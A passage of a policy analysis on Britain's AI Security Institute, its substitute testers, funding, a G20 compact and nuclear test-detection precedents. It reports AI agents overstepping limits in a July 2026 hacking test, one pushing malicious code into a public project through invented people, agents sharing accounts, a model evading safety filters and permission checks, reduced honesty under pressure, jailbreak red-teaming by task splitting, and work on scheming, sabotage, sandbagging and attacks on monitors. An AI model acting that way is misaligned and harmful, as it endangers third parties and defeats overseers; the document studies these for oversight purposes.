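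The members might instead agree to accept a test from any institute that followed the common methods. If CAISI were the best substitute for AISI, its test would also rise in value by £5m, to £9m, and the developer's gain from choosing AISI would fall back to £3m. The same £5m penalty would then be enough to make the developer refuse.

The network seems better suited to the second kind of agreement, since its members are writing methods that any competent tester can use. Its guidance is explicitly for "third-party evaluators", which include private firms as well as governments. This should improve AI testing worldwide, and Britain can fairly take some of the credit. But to gain leverage from it, AISI would have to remain better at testing than the evaluators it is helping to train.

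## What could make AISI replaceable

Anthropic launched Mythos 5.1 without involving AISI, but the system card, the report the company publishes with a new model, describes testing by at least four other outside organisations. If evidence like theirs satisfies customers and governments, developers have less reason to involve AISI.

### The testers Anthropic used instead

The best known of the four is METR, an American non-profit that studies how much AI models can do without human help. Most of its funding comes from donations, and it has said it takes no payment from AI companies for its evaluations, though it has accepted free use of their models. According to Anthropic, METR looked at how far Mythos 5.1 could automate AI research. A model good enough at this might speed up the development of its own successors.

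METR had ten working days with Mythos 5.1 and could read its reasoning. It ran a few tests, including an open-ended research task and a cut-down version of a contest to train a small language model as fast as possible. Mythos 5.1 generally beat the models then on sale and did especially well in the contest, but it fell short of experts where the work needed more judgement. METR concluded that the model probably couldn't reliably run research projects lasting several weeks by itself.

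METR based this mostly on what Anthropic told it, including scores on 212 benchmarks, answers to a questionnaire and an interview with an employee. If Anthropic had misjudged something, METR could easily have repeated the mistake. METR also said that it wasn't checking whether the model crossed any threshold in Anthropic's safety policy, so the company made that judgement itself. Still, METR was willing to question Anthropic's judgement. In its statement, which Anthropic printed, METR said that the company's staff may have overestimated how much an earlier model helped them.

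Anthropic hired the other three organisations, all firms, to attack the safeguards on Fable 5.1, the public version. Trajectory Labs spent about 74 hours and sent over 6,500 requests without finding a universal jailbreak. 10a Labs ran over 6,700 prompts and got nothing an attacker could use. Gray Swan used an automated attacker on 200 questions about hacking and got useful answers to two.

Trajectory Labs reported 11 possible breaks. Anthropic reviewed them and decided that one was permitted work and that the other ten came from splitting a task into requests that its rules allow. Four of those ten sessions ended in a working attack, with help from a weaker model. Anthropic expects that weaker models could have done as well alone. That may be right, but Anthropic was the customer, and it decided how serious its contractor's findings were. AISI decides for itself what to say about a model,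 although it too keeps much of its research private.

### What the substitutes left out

Neither METR nor the three firms tested Mythos 5.1 on anything like The Last Ones, an AISI range that simulates a company network. Anthropic measured the model's hacking ability itself, with four sets of exercises. In one, the model had to turn known crashes in the Firefox browser into working attacks, and it succeeded in 245 of 250 attempts. Unlike AISI's ranges, such exercises measure single steps of an attack, and this one has little room left to show improvement. Anthropic's July system card for Claude Opus 5 had included AISI's results from these ranges.

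METR and the three firms didn't cover biological weapons either. Anthropic judged, "with some uncertainty", that Mythos 5.1 could help someone with basic training make a known weapon but couldn't replace the rare experts needed to develop a new one. In June it had called the same judgement about Mythos 5 much less clear than for earlier models.

This is where AISI should be hardest to replace, because it can draw on classified intelligence, which the *Security Minister's speech to CYBERUK 2026* (2026) describes as something industry "cannot replicate". But Anthropic launched the model despite its own doubts and without AISI's help, even though the missing evidence may have mattered a good deal to the public.

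### Apollo Research and the developers' own staff

Some of AISI's work needs no secrets. Apollo Research, based in London, tests whether models scheme, or pursue hidden aims while appearing to cooperate. It has been funded by grants and paid work, and developers have given it early versions of their models. In 2025 it advised Anthropic not to release an early version of Claude Opus 4, and Anthropic published the advice. Apollo can catch a model lying without help from spies, though it would need their help to judge whether the model was hiding real knowledge of weapons.

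Cavanaugh and Camilleri count Apollo among the organisations that have grown up around AISI and the Bletchley summit. They also warn of growing competition from American non-profits and other public bodies. So Britain's early investment in testing has helped create some of AISI's substitutes, and AISI keeps improving them by giving away its tools. In June 2026 it released parts of the software behind its own evaluations.

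Developers most often use their own staff as a substitute for AISI. Anthropic ran most of the tests of Mythos 5.1 itself. Its employees can use the model without safeguards, study its internal workings and watch how it behaves in their colleagues' daily work. They also reported some unflattering results, including that Mythos 5.1 was less honest under pressure than recent Claude models. But Anthropic makes money when it releases a model, and its public reports leave out some of its evidence about how much AI is speeding up its research. Its staff also lack classified knowledge unless a government shares it, and an American company is more likely to get that knowledge from its own government, through CAISI.

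Outside testers usually get limited access, little technical information and not much time, but OpenAI gave AISI prototypes and weekly meetings. Some of AISI's lead over private testers therefore comes from its access. A developer could give METR or Apollo the same access, but it couldn't so easily give them AISI's links with the intelligence agencies.

### Pay and recruitment

AISI had just over 30 researchers in May 2024 and now has more than 100 technical staff, recruited on civil service pay. Staff below senior leadership can earn up to £145,000 a year, according to The Star, and many turned down multimillion-dollar packages from AI companies. Someone who chose the top salary over an offer of $2m a year would give up about nine-tenths of the money.

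People accept this for various reasons. Xander Davies, an American who leads the team that attacks models' safeguards, chose AISI over a technology job in San Francisco. Ian Hogarth, who co-founded the institute and now chairs it, was an early investor in Anthropic. He sold his shares after joining AISI to avoid a conflict of interest, and the company's value has since risen enormously.

Some staff call their time at AISI a "tour of duty", which suggests that they expect to leave. If technical employees stayed for two years on average, AISI would have to replace about 50 of them a year to stay the same size. If they stayed for four, it would have to replace about 25. A former employee at Anthropic or OpenAI may understand what AISI needs and help it get it. But former employees also take their skills to the developers' own teams, which makes those teams better substitutes for AISI.

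AISI's leadership has also changed recently. Adam Beaumont, a former head of AI at the intelligence agency GCHQ, was interim director in May 2026, and Henry de Zoete was running the institute by the autumn. A developer that shares its secrets partly because it trusts particular people may have to build that trust again with their successors.

### How much of the £500m is for AISI

The Budget of 28 October 2026 provided another £500m for testing frontier AI, improving cyber defences and protecting schools, hospitals and councils, according to the Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026). AISI's published share is 24%, the £120m that HM Treasury announced four days before the Budget.

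Koopman lists spending that could make up most of the rest: £165m for biosecurity, £70m for a centre to find weaknesses in critical infrastructure, £60m for an AI-powered "cyber shield", £40m for a unit to deal with rogue AI agents, and £24m for cyber security in public services. With AISI's money, these come to £479m, close to £500m, but the Prime Minister's Office didn't itemise its figure or mention biosecurity when describing it.

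The £120m is still a lot for AISI. The government's June 2025 Spending Review had given it £240m, according to Civil Service World's *Spending Review*. If AISI spent the new money evenly over three years, and all of it came on top of existing plans, its annual funding would rise from £66m to £106m.

The extra £40m a year would pay for more than 200 people at £145,000 each, plus 30% for pensions and other costs. AISI could therefore grow much bigger, but it might still lose the few people it most needs to companies that will pay them ten times as much. Raising the pay limit for 20 specialists might do more good than hiring 100 ordinary researchers, though ministers would have to defend salaries far above the Prime Minister's.

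The Budget may also make recruitment harder. The new £40m unit to detect and respond to AI agents acting outside their controls needs people with much the same skills as AISI's staff, and so does the AI Biosecurity Lab. Cavanaugh and Camilleri call the technical staff AISI's most critical asset and warn against overstretching them, for instance by asking the institute to run AI projects for the rest of the public sector.

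Computing power is less of a problem for tests of closed models, which run on machines the developer controls, and even the runs on Zero Energy were cheap. AISI's access to British supercomputers helps more with research on open-weight models. A public supercomputer can't run Mythos 5.1 unless Anthropic hands over the parameters, so more British computing power wouldn't make up for losing access.

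### The accident in July 2026

AISI also depends on its reputation for competence, which suffered in the summer of 2026. Between 25 and 28 July, AI agents in one of its hacking tests acted against real people and organisations on the internet. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026), published in early August, describes 19 such actions in 10 of 122 runs. In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project and invented people to press for the code's approval. A human maintainer rejected the code, and AISI found no evidence of real-world harm.

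Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of the actions, in nine of its 43 runs. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two, in one of its 35 runs. The gap between the models may be misleading because the runs weren't fully independent. One agent left public messages and reusable accounts for others working on the same challenge, and later agents found and used them.

AISI had given the agents open access to the internet so that they could download tools, so they hadn't escaped from a sealed environment. It had also turned off the developers' hacking filters to measure the agents' full ability, and hadn't told them to stay away from real people. In some runs, a mistake in the instructions also led the agent to treat going beyond the task as the only way to succeed. But agents misbehaved in some runs with correct instructions too.

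AISI noticed unusual traffic through its general security monitoring on the morning of 28 July, three days after the behaviour began. Within about an hour, staff had stopped all related evaluations, isolated the machines and cut off internal access to the most capable models. AISI then promised tighter limits on internet access, monitoring that could block an agent during a test, and better checks that each task was solvable. It also planned an independent review by METR, a possible substitute for AISI.

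The pause was fairly short, at least for some tests. AISI had tested GPT-6 Astra by the time OpenAI released it on 3 September, and later that month it published its study of the model's supply-chain attacks on simulated targets. On 1 October AISI described the security changes it had made and the work that remained. On 12 October the Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026) confirmed that AISI was evaluating the latest generation of models. In November AISI ran Zero Energy with GPT-6.2 Astra's hacking safeguards switched off, so it had evidently regained enough confidence to test a dangerous model without them.

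The accident was embarrassing for AISI, which advises others on containing AI agents. In March it had published a test of whether agents could break out of their sandboxes, and in early July it had described using frontier models to look for security mistakes on its own research platform. Yet by its own account, it had judged open internet access an acceptable risk with older models and hadn't reconsidered soon enough as the models improved.

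Companies have had similar failures. Willison (2026), a programmer who writes about AI, began his comments on AISI's report with "It happened again". The National CIO Review's *Frontier AI Agents Are Testing the Limits of Their Sandboxes* describes evaluations in which agents built on models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Moonshot AI went beyond their intended limits and reached real systems. A developer might struggle to find a tester that has had no failures. AISI also published its mistakes within about a week, which should count in its favour.

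OpenAI reacted mildly. It pointed out that the conditions didn't reflect ordinary use and said it would keep working with evaluators, according to eSecurity Planet's *UK AI tests found 19 unauthorized agent actions*. Its early sharing of GPT-6 Astra suggests it meant this. Anthropic withheld Mythos 5.1 about five weeks after the accident, in which its own model had behaved worst. The White House's request explains that decision better than the accident does, and nobody has reported that the accident played a part.

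The accident also produced something useful. In its August 2026 risk report, Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models from "very low" to "low", citing its uncertainty after recent disclosures about how models behaved in hacking tests. It kept the estimate at "low" when it released Mythos 5.1. AISI's report was probably one of the disclosures Anthropic had in mind.

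### Too many releases

Even a tester with good staff and a good reputation can run out of time. Between 1 and 22 September 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI released five models, counting Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 as one, and three of the five came out on the same day. If AISI had wanted ten working days with each of those three before release, as METR had with Mythos 5.1, it would have needed three teams at once just to cover these two companies.

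Testers can save time by concentrating on what has changed. *Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1*, an outside review of the system card, does this because system cards now appear so often and run to over 200 pages each. AISI has released a program, optstop, that also saves time by ending a test once its results are precise.

But a small change in a model's version number can come with a large change in what the model does. Mythos 5.1 did 1.6 to 2.1 times as well as Mythos Preview on one of Anthropic's tests of how well a model can secretly complete a forbidden side task. A tester who treated Mythos 5.1 as a minor update might have skipped that test.

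Rushing would most harm AISI's work on safeguards, because it can take months of attacks and repairs. If companies keep releasing models every few weeks, AISI may have to attack the safeguards that several models share instead of testing each model from scratch. Developers would benefit too, since repairing a shared filter could also protect the next model.

### Models that the public never sees

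Companies use their best models themselves before releasing them, but pre-deployment testing is based on the assumption that the danger begins at release. Anthropic was using an early version of Mythos Preview internally on 24 February 2026, according to *Claude Mythos Preview*, a summary of its system card. That was six weeks before the public announcement. Anthropic's risk report of August 2026 also discusses two models that the company has no plans to release publicly.

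A model can do harm inside a company if it has access to important systems or helps to build its successor. While Anthropic's staff were using Mythos 5.1 before its release, the company's monitoring caught the model working around safety filters and faulty permission checks. This happened in fewer than 0.01% of monitored outputs, and the model seemed to be trying to finish its task rather than pursuing aims of its own. At that rate, an outsider who looked at 300 outputs would have had at least a 97% chance of missing this behaviour. Only somebody with access to the company's records could find it reliably.

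AISI isn't well placed for this at present. Its researchers don't receive information about how developers train and create the leading models, according to The Star. METR may have an advantage because its method already relies on questionnaires, interviews and confidential information from developers. Neither a British law on sales nor the European Union's existing powers would help AISI much with a model that nobody sells.

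AISI has begun to adapt. In April 2026 it reported on tests of whether models would sabotage AI safety research, and in July on its attacks on the monitoring systems that frontier companies use internally. Attacking these systems lets AISI help a company catch bad behaviour without reading all its records. But the company still has to invite AISI in, and it has less reason to do so for an unreleased model, because there is no launch at which AISI's involvement could reassure people.

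### Why harder tests might help AISI

All this may make AISI more valuable, because the easy ways of testing are failing for everyone. Anthropic no longer relies much on its automated tests of AI research skill, since recent models have beaten the best human scores on many of them. It relied mainly on its staff's experience with Mythos 5.1 to decide that the model couldn't replace them. A skilled outsider can add more when a company's most important safety judgement rests on its employees' impressions than when a benchmark can give both sides the answer.

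A public body can also pay for tests that a private firm would find hard to sell. To build a range like Zero Energy, a commercial tester would need a customer willing to pay for five months' work that might soon be out of date. AISI can spread the cost by using the same range on several companies' models, which also lets it compare them. Anthropic's staff can't compare their model with OpenAI's next one before release, because OpenAI won't give them access to it.

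Whether this gives Britain more leverage depends on how fast the alternatives to AISI improve. In the earlier example, AISI's test was worth £10m to a developer and the best alternative was worth £4m, so AISI added £6m. Suppose harder problems double the value of AISI's test to £20m. If the value of the best alternative also doubles, to £8m, AISI adds £12m and can ask for more in return. But if METR or the developer's own team improves until its test is worth £16m, AISI adds only £4m, less than before, even though its own test is worth twice as much.

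AISI's best chance of staying ahead is probably in weapons testing, where other testers lack intelligence that they can't get by hiring. In testing for AI research and deception, METR and Apollo already do work that developers publish. Cavanaugh and Camilleri suggest that AISI could make use of such competitors by helping to set the requirements for private testers, with Britain's national accreditation body certifying those that pass. Better private testers would then extend AISI's influence. But this would take a political decision to widen AISI's remit, and some of its best people would have to check other testers instead of models.

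## Turning test evidence into a role in international agreements

Private testers can spread AISI's methods, but only other governments can give Britain a recognised role in applying them. Prime Minister Andy Burnham hopes to secure that role when Britain chairs the G20 group of large economies in 2027. He wants its leaders to sign a "Manchester Compact" on AI safety, and he used AISI's warnings to argue for it.

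### From a letter to a compact

On Saturday 28 November 2026 Burnham spoke to Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind. According to the Prime Minister's Office, he pressed both on what they were seeing in their own research. AISI's two directors dated their letter to him the next day. On Monday he quoted the letter to the Liaison Committee, a group of senior MPs who question the Prime Minister. His office published it that afternoon, ten minutes after the press release setting out his plans.

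The evidence and the policy therefore reached the public together, and readers could easily assume that one followed from the other. AISI had a narrower part, in which its directors reported test results, including GPT-6.2 Astra's failures as a supervisor of other models, and said that nobody can yet make a model reliably do what its developers intend. They also forecast that AI could advance faster than people's ability to control it, though they were "highly uncertain".

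The forecast depends partly on how far AI is already building its own successors. AISI can't measure this from outside, so the directors used figures from the companies. Faisal reports that OpenAI valued its research agents' usage in September at about twice what it paid its human researchers, not counting shares. Anthropic reported that AI led 26% of its research and development in August, up from under 1% in February. There is no particular reason to doubt these figures, but AISI relied on what companies chose to disclose about the question that seems to have alarmed the Prime Minister most. Companies could stop disclosing this information even if AISI kept its access to all their models.

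Burnham read the directors' caveat aloud to the MPs, according to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026), a Reuters report. In his written statement he said more firmly that the world "is approaching a dangerous tipping point". A government that wants to resist him can now quote his own experts' uncertainty, though he may be right to act before the evidence is conclusive.

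The Compact was the Prime Minister's proposal. He wants governments to agree on four "guardrails":

- People can control AI, tell when it is going wrong and step in.
- Developers are open about the risks and quick to report incidents.
- Independent experts can check that developers are managing the risks.
- AI serves good purposes, such as medicine, and stays out of the hands of people who would misuse it.

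AISI's findings support the first guardrail as an aim but also show how hard it would be to guarantee. A government can promise that developers will report incidents, because it can pass a law and fine those that don't, but it can't honestly promise that AI will do what we want while its own experts know of no way to ensure this. Negotiators would do better to ask for things developers can already do, such as monitoring what a model does and keeping a tested way to shut it down.

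The third guardrail matters most for British influence, because it would create work for bodies like AISI. But no test result can show that an international compact is the right response. Ministers could have used the same letter to argue for a British law or a private deal with Washington.

Foreign governments may also see AISI's warnings as part of Britain's negotiating position, because AISI is part of the British government and the Prime Minister asked it to publish the letter. AISI would gain credibility abroad by publishing findings that embarrassed ministers, as it did with its report on its own accident in July.

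Burnham promised that AISI would publish details of new international technical standards before the G20 leaders meet in Miami on 14 and 15 December, two weeks after his announcement. The network of institutes took much longer to agree on guidance for simple automated tests, so AISI's document can probably only start a discussion. Burnham has said that the world can't wait for his own summit in November 2027, but he hasn't said what he expects governments to sign before then.

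MPs on the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee have asked for evidence on a global convention on AI safety and security in 2027. This would be more ambitious than a G20 compact because a convention would normally bind the countries that ratified it, while a compact would be a political promise that the G20 couldn't compel anyone to keep.

### The replies so far

Neither the United States nor China is known to have formally replied to the Compact, so the best guide is how they behaved earlier in the year.

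The American position looks discouraging. On 1 September a White House official said the United States would ask G20 members not to create new bodies to oversee AI (Stan, 2026, *The US will ask the G20 not to build anything to govern AI*). Three weeks later Burnham used his first speech to the United Nations to promote global rules of a kind Trump rejects (Stan, 2026, *'Rise to this moment'*). Trump has called warnings that AI threatens human existence a "HOAX", though Burnham says the president accepts some of the risks.

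But the September request was about institutions. CAISI and AISI could apply common standards through the existing network without a new body, so Washington could accept those standards without changing its position. It might still refuse, and because the G20 works by consensus, one determined member can usually keep a sentence out of the final text.

China signed the Bletchley declaration in 2023, but its embassy wouldn't say whether it would attend the American-hosted G20 meeting on AI in September. That is weak evidence about whether it would sign an agreement in Manchester. However, Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (2026) describes the two countries as moving further apart, which would probably make an agreement that includes both harder to reach.

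Canada has come closest to supporting Britain. Before the September meeting it signalled that it would argue for balancing innovation with public trust and safety, but this was almost three months before Burnham set out his guardrails. The European Union already has its own law and presumably does not want a compact that weakens that law. The other members have given no known response.

As far as is known, the companies haven't publicly committed themselves either. Burnham wants them to work with AISI on the standards, and in September he said governments must take the biggest decisions about AI (Koopman, 2026, *UK to champion global AI rulebook during G20 presidency*). The Straits Times reports that Amodei has outlined a plan to put a "speed limit" on AI that improves itself. A company that slowed down would want to know that its rivals were slowing down too, so some developers may have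 more reason than their governments to want an outside body to check.

Burnham also faces splits within the British government, which Enikos' *«Συμμαχία των Προθύμων» για το AI* (2026), a Greek summary of a Politico analysis, lists among the obstacles to his plan. In October, Breese's *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety* (2026) described ministers struggling to agree on how far rules should go and which risks they should cover. Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026) reports that the government wants an international agreement before it passes a law of its own, so other countries' negotiators will surely ask why Britain wants them to accept independent checks that it doesn't require itself.

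Politico compares Burnham with Gordon Brown, the last British leader to chair the G20, who used the role to strengthen financial regulation after the 2008 crisis. The leaders who met in London in 2009 created the Financial Stability Board, which coordinates national regulators but can't give them orders. In 2026 its chair warned G20 finance ministers that AI-driven cyber risk was the most immediate threat to financial stability. The board is a good model for an AI body, but Washington has asked the G20 not to create institutions of this kind. Brown also had the advantage that London was one of the world's largest financial centres, so other countries needed British regulators to take part.

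### What an agreement could ask Britain to do

*International Institutions for Advanced AI* (Ho, Barnhart, Trager and colleagues, 2023) described four possible international bodies: a commission to establish what experts agree on, an organisation to set standards and perhaps monitor compliance, a partnership to widen access to advanced AI, and a joint project for safety research. AISI already does some of the commission's work as secretariat of the International AI Safety Report. The standards organisation would offer Britain more influence, but it would also require more from other governments.

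A country with good testers could play at least five roles in such bodies. The roles differ in whose consent Britain would need, what it would need to see, and what would happen if an American government turned against the arrangement.

| Role | Who must consent | Access needed | If Washington withdraws |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writing test standards | Governments and companies that use them | Recent models to try the tests on, many of them open-weight | Continues elsewhere, but American companies may ignore the standards |
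| Certifying other testers | Governments that rely on the certificates | The testers' methods, records and staff | Continues elsewhere |
| Hosting a secretariat | The members | No models | Continues with less authority |
| Supplying inspectors | The inspected country and its developers | Data centres, records and sometimes models | Ends in the United States |
| Issuing findings that trigger a duty | The developer's home government | Unreleased models without safeguards | Probably ends for American models |

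The roles that would best survive an American withdrawal also give Britain the least power over American companies. The next president takes office in January 2029, 14 months after the Manchester summit, and could drop a political declaration without asking Congress. A treaty would be harder to abandon, but it would need the votes of two-thirds of the Senate, and presidents have withdrawn from treaties too.

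Writing standards is the easiest role for AISI to get because it already does this work. The role would give it a seat in governance only if the Compact named AISI as the body that keeps the standards up to date.

To certify other testers, AISI could give each of them the same model with several faults hidden in it and count how many each tester finds. It could use an open-weight model, which wouldn't require a developer's permission. Governments would have to insist on certificates, though, because testers would otherwise have little reason to take a difficult exam.

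*International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager et al., 2023) proposed certifying whole countries. An international organisation would set minimum standards for overseeing AI, and each country would write and enforce its own rules to meet them. The organisation would check each country's oversight, while national regulators would oversee the companies. Members would ban imports of goods that relied on AI from uncertified countries, and could refuse to sell those countries specialised chips and other inputs.

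This would suit AISI's staff, who could advise on the standards and help judge other countries' testers without seeing an unreleased model. But although its own testers are skilled, Britain might fail the inspection because no law makes developers cooperate with them. The trade penalty would also be hard to use. If the United States stayed out, Britain would have to refuse goods and services that rely on American AI, which would hurt British businesses badly. The plan would work much better, and need much less enforcement, if the United States joined.

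A secretariat would give Britain regular contact with every member and some influence over the agenda. The G20 has no permanent staff, and its presidency changes each year. South Korea, which has its own testing institute, is due to take over in 2028. If Britain wants to run the Compact after its presidency ends, it needs the leaders to agree in Manchester.

Britain's most powerful role would be to issue findings that trigger a duty. Suppose the Compact required a developer to warn governments and wait 30 days before release if its model broke into a range like Zero Energy in more than half of 12 attempts. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12, so OpenAI would have had to wait.

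Less clear cases would cause arguments. A model with a true success rate of 40% would pass the halfway mark by luck about 16% of the time, and its developer would face an undeserved delay. A model with a true rate of 60% would escape the duty about a third of the time. AISI could reduce both error rates below 3% by running the test 100 times, which would cost roughly $17,000 at GPT-6.2 Astra's median price.

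So the statistical problem is easy to solve. It would be harder to get the American government to let British officials delay an American company's launch. The government might agree if CAISI had to confirm each finding, but then the government could block any finding it disliked. Developers would also become more careful about what they showed AISI, since a bad result could cost them a month's sales.

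### Can Britain be an honest broker?

In New York in September, Burnham said that Britain's relationships with the EU, the United States and China, together with AISI's expertise, could let it act as an "honest broker" (Stanciuc, 2026, *Andy Burnham seeks global AI deal via UK G20 presidency*).

Britain has no frontier company of its own to protect, so it has less reason than America or China to tilt the rules towards particular developers. Its experts can explain to both countries what a test result means. *How the UK Should Engage China at AI's Frontier* (Singer, 2024) describes AI safety as one of the few openings for cooperation between Britain and China. *The UK's AI Security Institute* (Taylor, 2026) credits AISI with keeping Britain in touch with America and China as they develop more powerful agents.

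But on the same trip Burnham announced an AI defence partnership with the United States. Carter (2026), in *British PM Burnham touts AI alliance with US*, reported that he promoted the alliance while presenting Britain as a possible bridge between countries. Chinese officials could reasonably wonder whether Britain would act as a bridge or as an American ally. AISI works closely with British intelligence, and it assessed the Chinese model Kimi K3 jointly with CAISI. It often gets access to American models before release, but it can test Chinese open-weight models only after they are released. The British government also relies on American companies for computing services and for the model credits for its new biosecurity laboratory.

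Two days after Stanciuc's report, Politico revealed that the White House had asked American companies to keep new models from AISI. If the White House can cut off AISI's access by asking, China may suspect that the White House can also influence AISI's findings by threatening to do so. Even if AISI resisted such pressure, China would have no way of knowing.

An "honest broker" can be a go-between, who carries offers and explains each side to the other, or a referee, who decides who has broken the rules. Britain is better suited to the first role. A go-between can favour one side, and this can even help. Kydd (2003), in *Which Side Are You On?*, argued that a government is more likely to believe a mediator's advice to hold back if the mediator is on its side, because a neutral one might say anything to keep the peace. If Britain told Washington that China would refuse a particular limit, American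 officials might take the warning more seriously than if it came from a neutral country. But Chinese officials would have less reason to trust Britain's account of what America wanted.

A referee needs both sides to accept its decisions, and Britain's closeness to America makes that much harder. AISI could reduce this problem by testing American and Chinese models with the same published methods and releasing its records. But it couldn't publish the methods or records of classified weapons tests, or release developers' confidential information.

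Chatham House's *How the UK should push for safer AI* (Krasodomski, December 2026) argued that Britain can use the G20 presidency to lead on preventing loss of control over AI, but needs both the United States and China on board. This is surely right about any limit on frontier development, because companies in those two countries make most of the leading models. If only one of them accepted a limit, its companies would fear falling behind and press their government to leave.

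Some kinds of agreement depend less on the United States and China taking part. Without them, a group of willing countries could still share incident reports, accept each other's tests or refuse to buy untested models for public services. Developers who wanted those customers would then have a reason to comply. This would be useful, but it wouldn't stop a company in California or Beijing from training a dangerous model and using it internally.

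Good diplomacy may not be enough to get both the United States and China to join. In March, Chatham House (2026) described international coordination on AI as "close to impossible" at present because the two countries put national advantage first. It advised governments and companies to prepare for a crisis caused by AI and plan how to use it to bring countries together. That suggests a more modest standard for judging the Compact. Even if Manchester produces only vague promises, Britain could leave a draft text, agreed methods and a list of contacts so that governments wouldn't have to start from nothing after a disaster.

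### Checking promises instead of testing models

A serious agreement would need verification, which means checking whether its parties are keeping their promises. Britain could specialise in this, but AISI's experience covers only part of the work. Its testers start with a model and examine what it can do. Verification would also require finding out whether anyone had broken a promise, perhaps using a model that inspectors had never seen.

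Suppose America and China agreed that no company would begin a training run above a certain size without telling the other government. AISI could test every model either country released and still learn very little about whether they were complying, because the forbidden model might be in an undeclared data centre. Also, while OpenAI wanted AISI to find holes in its filters so that it could repair them, a government breaking a treaty would do its best to make the inspectors fail.

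Even a simple promise takes some work to check. If a developer promised to sell only the model that AISI had tested, it could give AISI a digital fingerprint of that model, a short code calculated from all its parameters that changes if anyone alters even one of them. An inspector could later calculate the fingerprint of the model running in the developer's data centre and compare the two. The inspector wouldn't need to take a copy of the model, but would need to be sure that the developer hadn't rigged its machines to report a false code. A match also wouldn't reveal whether the developer had weakened the filters around the model since the test.

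Checking how a developer trained a model is harder. Shavit (2023), in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, proposed a three-part system. Advanced chips would occasionally save a snapshot of the model they were training. The developer would keep records detailed enough to prove to an inspector that the training run had produced those snapshots. Governments would track chip sales so that nobody could secretly collect enough chips for a large run.

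Inspectors wouldn't have to examine every chip. If a country declared a million chips and secretly used 10,000 of them for a forbidden run, an inspector who checked 300 at random would have about a 95% chance of picking at least one of those 10,000. But if the 10,000 chips were instead in an undeclared building, the chance would be zero, however many declared chips the inspector checked. Governments would have to find such a building through other evidence, such as satellite images, electricity use, purchase records or a whistleblower.

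AISI has some of the right skills. It has attacked the systems companies use to monitor their own models, and could attack verification tools in the same way to see how a cheat might fool them. Its auditing game on sandbagging was also useful practice. But it would need to hire specialists in chip design, secure hardware and arms inspection, and its existing staff are already busy.

The strongest argument for the investment is that Britain could develop much of the technology without anyone's permission. AISI could test a verification tool without an unreleased American model. It could train small models on a British public supercomputer and ask one team to hide a forbidden training run while another tried to detect it. The White House could make this harder by restricting chips or technical help, but it couldn't stop the work just by asking OpenAI and Anthropic to delay sharing a model.

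Demand for the tools is much less certain, because the agreement that would use them doesn't exist. Suppose Britain spent £20m a year for five years and thought there was a one in ten chance of a serious agreement in that time. The £100m would be worth spending if having the tools ready for an agreement was worth at least £1bn. They could easily be worth that to the world if they made an agreement possible, but most of the benefit would go to other countries, while British taxpayers would pay for all of it.

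Britain would still need consent to use the tools. An inspector can't enter an American or Chinese data centre unless that country's government agrees. American chip companies might also have to change their products. If AISI published its designs, other countries could copy them, just as they can copy its testing software.

Publishing the design would still be sensible, because neither China nor America is likely to install a secret British device next to its most valuable models. China would worry about British intelligence, and America about spying by any country. Britain could invite engineers from both countries to inspect the design, build their own copies and try to cheat the device. If both teams failed, each government would have a reason to trust the device without having to trust Britain.

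## What earlier cases show about expertise without possession

Governments have often had to design checks that their rivals would trust, especially for nuclear weapons. Sweden and Norway did much of this work without having any of these weapons. Britain helped build the first atomic bomb but then lost access to American nuclear research. These cases give some idea of when technical skill brings lasting influence over a technology that other countries own.

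### Sweden and the detection of nuclear tests

In September 1957 the United States held its first fully contained underground nuclear test, Rainier. The US Atomic Energy Commission announced that no instrument more than 400 km away had detected the explosion. It raised the figure to 3,700 km after scientists protested, according to *The GSE Story* (Console, 2025). The new figure was also doubtful, because the Alaskan record behind it contained many other signals of similar strength. Governments were starting to discuss a ban on tests, and a country could easily break a ban if nobody abroad could detect its explosions. Other countries therefore had good reason to want their own instruments.

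An underground explosion sends waves through the Earth, and seismometers in other countries can record them without anyone's permission. P waves, the fastest, travel at about 8 km a second at moderate distances, while slower Lg waves travel at about 3.5 km a second. If the Lg waves arrive 100 seconds after the P waves, the distance d in kilometres satisfies

d/3.5 − d/8 = 100

so the explosion happened about 620 km away.

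A group of seismometers, called an array, also shows which direction the waves came from, because they reach the nearest instruments first. Averaging the readings from 25 seismometers cuts random noise to about a fifth, so an array can pick up weaker signals. Norwegian scientists tried this with six seismometers in an area 2 km across. Half of their location estimates fell within about 30 km of those from the whole Nordic network, according to Ringdal, Mykkeltveit and Kværna in *NORSAR and the Nuclear Test Ban*. Seismologists can usually tell an explosion from an earthquake, because an explosion pushes rock outwards in all directions, while in an earthquake it slips along a fault.

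A 1969 study by seismologists from ten countries found that they could easily detect nuclear tests of 10 kilotons or more anywhere in the world, but that tests below one kiloton were hard to detect, especially if the tester muffled them.

Sweden opened a seismic station near Hagfors in the same year to record nuclear tests and share the data with other countries. At the opening, the disarmament minister, Alva Myrdal, said that "the globe is very small thanks to the seismological instruments", according to *Upgrade of the Swedish auxiliary seismic array AS101 in Hagfors*. Sweden could record signals from Soviet tests within its own borders even if the Soviet Union kept Swedish inspectors away from the test sites.

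Sweden turned this skill into a diplomatic role. After a 1973 meeting of experts in Geneva, two Swedish researchers, Hans Israelsson and Ola Dahlman, concluded that occasional meetings would achieve little. They wanted a permanent group with clear instructions from governments. Sweden proposed one, and in July 1976 the United Nations disarmament conference in Geneva created the Group of Scientific Experts (GSE). Its members came from both sides of the Cold War. Ulf Ericsson of Sweden chaired it until he died in 1982, and Dahlman then led it until it finished its work in 1996.

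By 1978 the group had designed a network of more than 50 stations. Each would send brief measurements of every event to international data centres and supply full recordings on request. The group tested its ideas in three worldwide exercises, starting in 1984, 1991 and 1995. When negotiations on the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty began in 1994, the experts had already done much of the technical work. The United Nations adopted the treaty in 1996, and Ringdal and colleagues say that the 1978 design became the basis of its monitoring system.

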